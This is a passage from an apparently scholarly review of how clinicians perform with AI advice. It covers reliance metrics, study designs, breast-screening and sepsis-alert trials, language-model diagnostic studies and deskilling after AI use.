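Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a team of clinician and AI is worth keeping only if it does better than either alone. In the six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Researchers who compared the team only with clinicians alone would have reported a success in all six. If a hospital has other reasons to keep the clinician, such as accountability or unusual cases, an improvement over the clinician alone is enough to justify using the AI. The comparison with the AI alone then shows how much accuracy the hospital gives up by leaving the decision to the clinician.

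### One hundred chest films

In this invented example, a radiologist reads 100 chest films and says whether each one shows pneumonia. She then sees a network's answer and may change her own.

| Who is right before the advice | Films | Radiologist right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | 6 |
| Only the network | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

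Out of 100 films, the radiologist alone is right about 70 and the network alone about 80. Together they are right about 78, which is augmentation because it beats the radiologist alone, but not complementarity because it doesn't beat the network alone. If the radiologist had always chosen the right answer when the two disagreed, she would have been right about 90. Both gave the same wrong answer on the other ten, so choosing between them could not help.

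Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure what happens in the 30 cases where the two disagree:

relative AI reliance = corrections accepted / cases where only the AI was right = 12/20 = 60%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where only the clinician was right = 6/10 = 60%

In 8 of the 20 cases where only the network was right, the radiologist rejected advice that would have corrected her, which is under-reliance. In 4 of the 10 cases where only she was right, she switched to the network's wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is also the clearest form of automation bias, because she had the right answer before she saw the network's.

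The two rates determine the team's score:

films right = 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

If her self-reliance stayed at 60%, she would have to accept at least 15 of the network's 20 corrections to beat it.

Researchers need to report both rates, because one can rise while the other falls. If the radiologist accepted 15 corrections but kept only 3 of her own right answers, the team would still score 78. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples accepted more corrections than people who saw explanations based on features, but kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no examples.

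### Other ways of counting

Many studies report how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The radiologist ends up right in 72 of the 80 cases where the network is right (90%) and in 6 of the 20 where it is wrong (30%). These rates are r and w in the team accuracy formula, and they are enough to calculate the score of 78. But they don't measure how often the advice changed her answer. She already had the right answer in 60 of the 72 cases. In 10 of the 14 cases where she ended up with the network's wrong answer, she had given that answer before seeing the advice.

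*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Ten used this older way of counting and ten used Schemmer's. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched their answer. Neither rate shows whether the advice helped. The radiologist's final answer agrees with the network on 86 films, and she switches on 16. Twelve switches correct an error and four create one. If eight had corrected an error and eight had created one, both rates would be the same, but she would be right about only 70 films, as many as without the advice.

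Schemmer's rates leave out every case in which the clinician and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whom she relied on. They therefore miss cases in which she abandons an answer that both had right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, she can also reach one that neither had proposed. For example, a doctor may suspect pneumonia while the AI suggests heart failure, and the disagreement may make her look again and find a clot in the lung. In such tasks, a team can score higher than it would by always choosing the better of the two first answers.

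Low self-reliance is sometimes justified. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, people cannot learn to recognise random errors. If all the network's errors were random, the radiologist would do best to follow it every time and score 80. Complementarity is possible only if she can tell from the film, or from something else she knows, when the network is likely to be wrong.

Counting right answers also ignores changes in confidence. Khosravi and Huo therefore score probabilities. If a clinician gives a probability p, and y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, the score is:

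1 − (p − y)²

A doctor who raises her estimate of the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 80% for a patient who has it improves her score from 0.84 to 0.96, although her answer is "yes" both times.

### Four study designs

In a reader study, many clinicians judge the same set of past cases with and without the AI. Because the cases are old, researchers usually know the right answers, and they can also run the model alone on the same cases for comparison. These studies need many readers as well as many cases. If five radiologists each read 200 films, the 1,000 readings are not independent, and a result that depends on one unusually cautious radiologist may not hold for others. Readers may also remember a film from the first round. Khosravi and Huo give this warning about the studies they reanalysed, and add that reader studies are not deployments, since the readers know that no patient is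 waiting for their answer.

In vignette experiments, doctors judge written cases and researchers decide what the AI will recommend. The researchers can plant a wrong recommendation in a case that most doctors get right on their own and count how many change their minds. This is the most direct way to measure automation bias, because a good model might make too few errors to study in a hundred ordinary cases. Researchers can also simulate the AI in a reader study. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies with real or simulated AI. In one, 21 medical professionals at a hospital in Siena classified 20 heart tracings with the help of a simulated system. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's, so studies that use them show how doctors respond to particular errors, but not how often doctors will encounter them.

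In a crossover trial, each clinician works both with and without the AI, in random order. Half the doctors might use it in March and not in April, while the others do the reverse. Comparing each doctor with herself removes differences in skill between doctors, so the trial needs fewer participants. But what a doctor learns from using the AI in March may change how she reads films without it in April, which would distort the comparison.

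In a randomised trial in patient care, researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole wards to groups with or without the AI, then track the patients' outcomes. Only this design directly tests whether patients do better. It is also the hardest to carry out, because most changes in diagnosis do not change the outcome. Suppose an AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 78%, as in the example, and saves the lives of one in 20 of the additional patients diagnosed correctly. Mortality would fall by 0.4 percentage points. If mortality without the AI were 10%, a trial would need about 87,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Researchers often measure an earlier outcome instead, such as the time until treatment starts.

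Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that in trials of AI advice, the clinician receives the advice but researchers measure the outcome in the patient. A trial can therefore find no benefit even if the advice was good, for example because the alert appeared after the doctor had left the patient's record.

Randomised trials in patient care rarely let the AI decide alone. They can therefore show whether clinicians do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but usually not whether the two together do better than either alone (complementarity). Researchers can run the model on the control group without showing clinicians its output, then check its diagnoses later. They still would not know how those patients would have fared if someone had acted on the model's advice.

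Developers had used randomised trials to validate only 22 (4%) of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, according to an analysis cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026).

After a hospital adopts an AI, it records only the results of the clinician and the AI working as a team. To learn how either would have done alone, it has to repeat some cases with just the clinician or just the AI. Running a model again costs little, but a second reading by a radiologist is expensive. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing the repeats at random, with a higher probability for cases whose result is hard to predict and for whichever comparison is harder to settle, the team against the clinician or the team against the AI. If a film has a 20% chance of a second reading, the result of that reading counts five times, to make up for similar films that nobody read again. In simulations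 where one comparison was much harder than the other, this method confirmed in 77% of runs that the team beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, compared with 65% for a standard method. It did worse than the standard method when the comparisons were equally hard.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Schemmer's rates can be calculated only if the clinician commits to an answer before she sees the advice. If the network's answer appears together with the film, a researcher can see that the radiologist gave the same wrong answer as the network on 14 films, but cannot separate the 4 she would have got right alone from the 10 she would have got wrong anyway. A separate group of radiologists working without AI would average 70, which would reveal the gain of 8 but not how it came about.

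Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first judgement before showing the AI's advice and four showed the advice at once; some did both. The first judgement makes the measurement possible but can also change the result. A radiologist who has examined the film and written down "no pneumonia" can weigh her own reasons against the network's answer, and she may be reluctant to change her mind. Raees and Papangelis list methods that force people to think for themselves among those that improved reliance. If a hospital's software shows the network's answer as soon as the film opens, a study that asked for a first judgement may underestimate automation bias there.

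### Extra disease and extra errors

In a screening programme where 6 people in 1,000 have cancer, 200 randomly chosen films would contain about one cancer, so researchers add more films that show cancer. Suppose half of the 200 films show cancer, and AI raises the radiologists' sensitivity from 80% to 90% but lowers their specificity from 95% to 90%. They read 175 films correctly without AI and 180 with it, which looks like an improvement.

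Among 10,000 people in the real programme, the same change would find 6 more cancers and cause 497 more false alarms. Overall accuracy would fall from about 95% to 90%. The change might still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm a missed cancer and a false alarm do. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, so that a hospital can apply them to its own patients. Applying them this way still assumes that radiologists behave the same way in both settings, but a radiologist who expects cancer on half the films may be quicker to call a faint shadow suspicious.

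Including more AI errors in a study than the AI would normally make has a similar effect. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to pick out fake hotel reviews. Their AI was right about 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that the AI was right about only half. Participants who saw no explanations were right 55.5% of the time before the AI's advice and 53.9% after it. They accepted 30% of the AI's corrections and kept 72% of their own right answers when the AI contradicted them.

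The AI's effect on people's accuracy depends on how often its advice is right, so this result does not show that it made them worse at the task in general. If the two rates had stayed the same, and people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, advice that was right 86% of the time would have raised their accuracy to about 65%. But the rates might change, since people who see fewer errors may follow the AI more readily. They would then accept more of its corrections but notice fewer of its mistakes.

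### Repeated use

A reader study that lasts an afternoon measures how clinicians respond to an unfamiliar tool, but in a hospital they may use it for years. Some will come to accept its output without checking it, some will tire of its alerts, and others will learn where it goes wrong. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, most of them medical, dealt with such changes.

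They define four effects. In this invented example, all the doctors are in the sixth month of a trial. Those who have never had the AI are right for 72% of patients, and those who first receive it this month are right for 80%. Doctors who have had it from the start are right for 76%, and those who had it until this month are right for 68%.

| Effect | Comparison in the sixth month | Result |
|---|---|---|
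| Immediate | AI for the first time, against never | 80 − 72 = +8 |
| Habituation | AI from the start, against AI for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | AI from the start, against never | 76 − 72 = +4 |
| Skilling | AI just withdrawn, against never | 68 − 72 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not that half of the initial gain had disappeared. Wang and Baiocchi suggest responding to such a loss with further training, or by showing advice only in the cases where it helps most. They also recommend interviews, because the numbers do not show whether doctors have come to rely on the AI too much or to ignore it. If performance instead fell at first and later improved, the hospital could have doctors practise on training cases first.

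The negative skilling effect means the doctors have become worse at working without AI. A hospital would want to know this before its AI system breaks down or its contract ends.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some clinicians have the AI throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. A trial with five periods has ten such schedules, each needing at least one clinician. This leaves fewer clinicians for estimating the global effect, so a small hospital group may do better with a simple trial of AI against no AI.

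Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the clinician sees the AI's output. This gives many comparisons but mixes the effects, because a doctor applies what she has learned from the AI to the cases where she doesn't have it. With the figures above, if seeing the AI in half of her cases were enough to produce the full changes in behaviour, the trial would compare 76% with 68% and estimate a benefit of 8 points, twice the true global effect. Wang and Baiocchi show that the simple estimate from such trials is also biased when clinicians develop automation bias, grow tired of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the AI.

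Their framework assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial and gives a single recommendation. They therefore place many language models outside its scope, but think the same ideas apply. The framework also assumes that one clinician's access to the AI does not affect another's decisions, which is doubtful on a ward where doctors discuss their patients.

### Time, workload and trust

An AI that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be valuable if it saves time. If it cut the time to read a film from three minutes to two, a radiologist with 100 films would save 100 minutes. Researchers have to measure this under conditions close to the real workflow, because asking clinicians for a judgement before they see the AI's output adds a step and makes the AI look slow. With an alert system, staff also have to check false alarms, so a useful measure is the number of alerts they check to find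 one patient who needs help. Hekler and Buettner report that doctors tend to reject systems that make them enter data twice or disrupt their routines, even if the systems perform well.

Studies often ask clinicians how much they trust an AI. Schemmer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A doctor might distrust a sepsis alert but follow it because her hospital's policy requires it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

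A general rating of trust doesn't measure whether clinicians follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. With the 100 films, a radiologist who always trusted the network would score 80, and one who never did would score 70. To reach 90, she would have to trust it on the 20 films where only the network is right and distrust it on the 10 where only she is right. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

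### DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI

Researchers and journals have agreed on what reports of such studies should contain. The CONSORT-AI guideline, from September 2020, applies to randomised trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers how people interacted with the AI, the skills they needed to use it, and the analysis of errors. For example, a trial of the X-ray network would have to explain whether radiologists saw its answer before or after giving their own.

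DECIDE-AI, a guideline from May 2022, applies to small, early studies of AI in live care, before a large trial. A panel of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on its 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. According to the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the medical problem and current practice, the intended patients and users, the AI's place in the care pathway, and its intended effect, including on patients. Under the guideline, they should also report results on safety and on human factors, meaning how people use the system in practice.

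Guidelines of this kind govern what researchers report, so they cannot supply a comparison that a study never made. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* explains that DECIDE-AI deliberately omits users' trust in a clinical AI, because there is no accepted way to measure it, and the interpretability of the output, because a system's clinical value may not depend on it.

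## How clinicians perform with opaque models

Clinicians usually do better with AI than without it, but they seldom do better than the AI alone. The same holds for people in other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

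That shortfall depended on the task and on who was stronger alone. A positive number in this table means complementarity.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

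The average is a poor guide to what a given hospital should expect. Almost all the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments. The participants included students and people hired online as well as doctors, and the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models were released.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same studies and attributes the poor average to designs that took too little account of how people learn. Someone who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong cannot learn when to overrule it. Radiologists may have the same problem, because they often find out only months later, if ever, whether a film they cleared showed an early cancer.

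### Reviews of healthcare studies

Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Qian's (2026) summary of their results in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other.

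Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 87 studies (86 elsewhere in the paper) that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported better results with AI.

This count is a poor measure of how much AI helps. Strong's team accepted each study's own definition of success, which could be accuracy, speed or user acceptance, and they warn against reading the count as a pooled estimate. The count also gives a small reader study the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients. Most of the studies did not measure patient outcomes. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged the AI by patients' clinical outcomes.

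Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 could not show complementarity, meaning that clinicians using AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone.

### Why teams rarely beat a better model

Suppose a doctor alone is right for 70 of 100 patients and a model is right for 90. Both are right for 66 patients, only the model for 24, only the doctor for 4, and neither for 6.

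To improve on her own score, the doctor has to accept at least five of the model's 24 corrections, even if she gives up all four right answers that only she had. To beat the model, she has to accept at least 21 of the 24, even if she keeps all four. A doctor therefore needs little skill in judging advice to achieve augmentation, but a great deal to achieve complementarity with a model much better than she is.

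If the doctor is the one who is right about 90 patients, she does better with the AI than either would alone, as long as she corrects more wrong answers than she gives up right ones. Vaccaro's team suspect that she is also better at choosing between her answer and the AI's. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know birds well can probably tell when the AI has named the wrong one, but people who do little better than guessing at fake reviews have no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

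If this explanation is right, complementarity will become rarer as models improve, unless clinicians keep knowledge the models lack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the experiments they pooled divided the work this way in advance, which is too few to show whether it helps.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest trial of AI in screening, used a commercial deep learning system to select which mammograms needed two readers.

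In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI system that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth fell at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram and the AI analysed none of them.

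*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed these cancers or could not catch them because they grew too late.

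| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would increase interval cancers by at most 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim. That range means AI could plausibly have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased them by nearly a fifth.

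Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help those women. Some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and do not always become dangerous. Higher sensitivity does not show that the extra detections helped, because every cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not set out to measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

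All the readings were done at one hospital unit, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, 14 of the 16 radiologists who did the reading had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A screening programme with less experienced staff might get different results from a single reading.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence in this field that clinicians can work well with a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. This may be partly because the protocol left them fewer decisions about how far to trust the model. For example, radiologists did not have to judge whether a score of 4 justified skipping the second reading, because the protocol specified it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show complementarity, meaning that clinicians and AI together perform better than either alone.

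Some screening systems make decisions without a clinician. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI checked photographs of the retina for damage, without a specialist reading them. It detected 87.2% of cases, with a specificity of 90.7%, and met the targets agreed for FDA authorisation.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

When a radiologist sees a model's estimate and has to form her own, she needs to combine two pieces of evidence. If they are independent, the correct rule is:

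odds after both = odds before × strength of her evidence × strength of the AI's evidence

Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 20% before anyone looks at the chest X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 4. The clinician's reading multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 50%. The AI's reading also multiplies the odds by 4. If the two readings rest on independent evidence, together they raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if both rest on the same white patch, the AI's output adds no information, and the probability should stay at 50%. Most real cases fall between these extremes.

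In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), professional radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the AI did not do so consistently. Its predictions helped when they were confident but could reduce accuracy when they were uncertain.

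Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated it as independent evidence although it partly rested on the same features of the film. Unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, the best policy in the experiment was to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist using AI.

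The radiologists were judging past cases in an experiment, and with long use they might have learned how much weight to give the AI. Opacity could well contribute to the double counting, but the experiment had no interpretable model for comparison.

Radiologists can also give a prediction too much weight. Sánchez summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%.

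These figures show that even experts follow wrong advice, but they do not predict how often experts would do so in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. The result may also differ from Agarwal's because a suggested grade is easier to accept outright than a probability.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For cancers that the AI had not marked, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests a risk for programmes like the Swedish one, where a low score sends a mammogram to a single radiologist who can see the score. MASAI's results are somewhat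 reassuring, because if radiologists had become much less vigilant, the trial should have recorded more interval cancers.

### A sepsis alert and its users

A sepsis alert is harder for clinicians to check than a mark on an image, because they cannot verify it by looking at one spot. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when it detects signs of sepsis. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined its use at five American hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

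The study does not prove that the alert saved these lives, because it was not randomised. It compared patients whose alerts clinicians responded to quickly with patients whose alerts they did not. Clinicians may respond sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and such patients might do better even without an alert. The adjustment can remove only differences that the records capture.

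A randomised trial of a stroke alert avoided this problem, though it measured a less important outcome. According to Sánchez, four stroke centres started using software that detects a blocked artery on a brain scan and notifies the team. They started at different times, in random order. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

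TREWS is more informative about how clinicians treat an alert they cannot fully trace. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that a physician or another senior clinician evaluated 89% of alerts. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the evaluated alerts, so they did not accept whatever the system flagged. The figures do not show how many of the unconfirmed alerts were correct.

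Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians at hospitals that used a machine learning system. The clinicians had come to trust the system without a deep understanding of machine learning. Their trust came from experience with it, endorsement by experts and evidence that it had been validated. It also mattered to them that the decision remained theirs, and they saw the system as a partner rather than a substitute for their own judgement.

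This resembles what the pathologists in Cai's study wanted, and it supports London's view that evidence of reliability can replace an explanation. But TREWS's developers took part in the research, and the sample of 20 clinicians was small. The interviews also concerned trust rather than appropriate reliance, so they do not show whether clinicians acted on the right alerts.

### Language models and written cases

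Trials of language models mostly use written cases, so researchers can easily give the same cases to the model alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases either with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Graders scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

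At least one other randomised trial has tested open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez calls this trial the only one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a more structured way for clinicians to work with a model, using 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the model's assessment before giving their own scored 85% on average, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who worked with it.

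The trials used different cases and models, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that the procedure affects how well physicians perform, even though neither procedure made the model less opaque. A physician with a chat window can ask a vague question, or skip the model's answer once she has a diagnosis in mind. A written list of disagreements makes a good suggestion harder to overlook.

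*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on ignored suggestions. The team has since extended the paper with an April 2026 study of physicians. The cases came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary.

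In the study, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases. For two they could use conventional resources without AI, for two they had a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, AI included. The order varied between physicians. The score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes:

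score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Actions count for more when getting them wrong could cause severe harm.

Physicians scored higher with the AI assistant, or with access to any resource, than with conventional resources alone. The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. Among physicians with access to AI, those who used it scored higher than those who did not. This comparison was not randomised, so the physicians who used AI may have differed in skill or may have used it for different cases.

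In the 222 cases where physicians consulted the assistant, they sent it 1.8 messages on average. They often left out appropriate actions it suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's answers alone.

A hypothetical case shows how combining the physician's and the assistant's plans can score higher than either plan alone, even if nobody judges which suggestions to trust. Ten actions are appropriate, and all count equally. The physician lists five of them and nothing else, so her precision is 100%, her recall 50% and her score 0.67. The assistant lists seven appropriate actions and one inappropriate one, for a score of 0.78. If four of the appropriate actions appear on both lists, the combined plan has eight appropriate actions and one inappropriate one, for a score of 0.84.

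This works because most of the severe errors in the study's test of the models were omissions, and one list can fill gaps in another. It would work less well for a diagnosis, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. Following every suggestion also carries a risk, because some models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

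The scoring may favour language models somewhat. The automatic grader counted anything a plan did not state as an omission. Models spell out every follow-up visit and piece of advice, while physicians may take some of them for granted. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving physicians nearly the same instructions as the models, but they acknowledge that the grader was strict. The physicians wrote plans for cases on a screen, so the results may not apply to patients in hospital or to routine visits.

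According to Sánchez, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI were randomised to receive either a language model's normal suggestions or a version with serious errors deliberately added in three of the six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Part of the gap may come from the help that good suggestions gave the other group, because the trial had no group that worked without advice. The results show that the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, but not whether it helped, since everyone had taken it.

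Physicians may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A colleague can explain her reasons and answer questions, so this result makes it less likely that opacity alone explains automation bias.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians using language models and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. Clinicians wrote better documents with a model's help, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving.

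Combining independent judgements may achieve complementarity more easily than giving one clinician advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses. People and AI made different kinds of error, so each could make up for the other's. As with the combined plans, nobody had to understand the AI's reasoning. The study used only written cases, and a hospital using this method would have to pay several clinicians to assess the same patient.

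### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Every result so far concerns clinicians using AI, but a 2025 study from Poland examined how they perform without it after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the live video. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which AI increased the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

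The Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres. It included only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

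The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them.

The design cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI for the same six months. Anything else that changed in that time could have caused the fall. Detection may vary with the season, and the patients may have differed, particularly if the AI's arrival changed which patients had a colonoscopy without it. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary adjustment. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design could measure such a skilling effect properly.

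Even if the effect is real, patients may not be worse off overall, because a centre that uses AI for every colonoscopy could still detect more adenomas than before. The loss would matter when the system fails, or for patients whose doctor moves to a hospital without it.

### Opaque models against no model

Opaque models helped clinicians in the mammography and colonoscopy trials, which shows that clinicians can use a model well without understanding how it works. The trials described here don't test Rudin's rule, because none of them gave another group of clinicians an interpretable model for the same task.

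For the same reason, the disappointing results are not evidence against opacity. A physician who ignores good suggestions from GPT-5.4 might also ignore an interpretable score. A radiologist who adopts a wrong grade might adopt it just as readily from an interpretable network that compares the mass with past cases, and a doctor could stop searching the bowel carefully whether the detector is opaque or interpretable. Only a direct comparison of clinicians' performance with the two kinds of model could test Hatherley and colleagues' argument.

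A trial comparing opaque and interpretable models in real screening would have to be very large. If radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with an opaque network and 6.0 with an interpretable one, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many as MASAI had. A reader study could start with far fewer cases, including some that each model gets wrong.

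## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Hatherley and colleagues' argument depends on clinicians making better decisions with a model they understand. In the team accuracy formula, this requires a higher r, the clinician's chance of ending up right when the model is right, or a higher w, the chance of ending up right when the model is wrong. Many people hope mainly for a higher w, because a doctor who sees a bad reason should distrust the advice based on it. To test this, researchers have to give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation, and some of the advice has to be wrong. Few experiments meet both conditions, and most of those date from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers or simulated advice.

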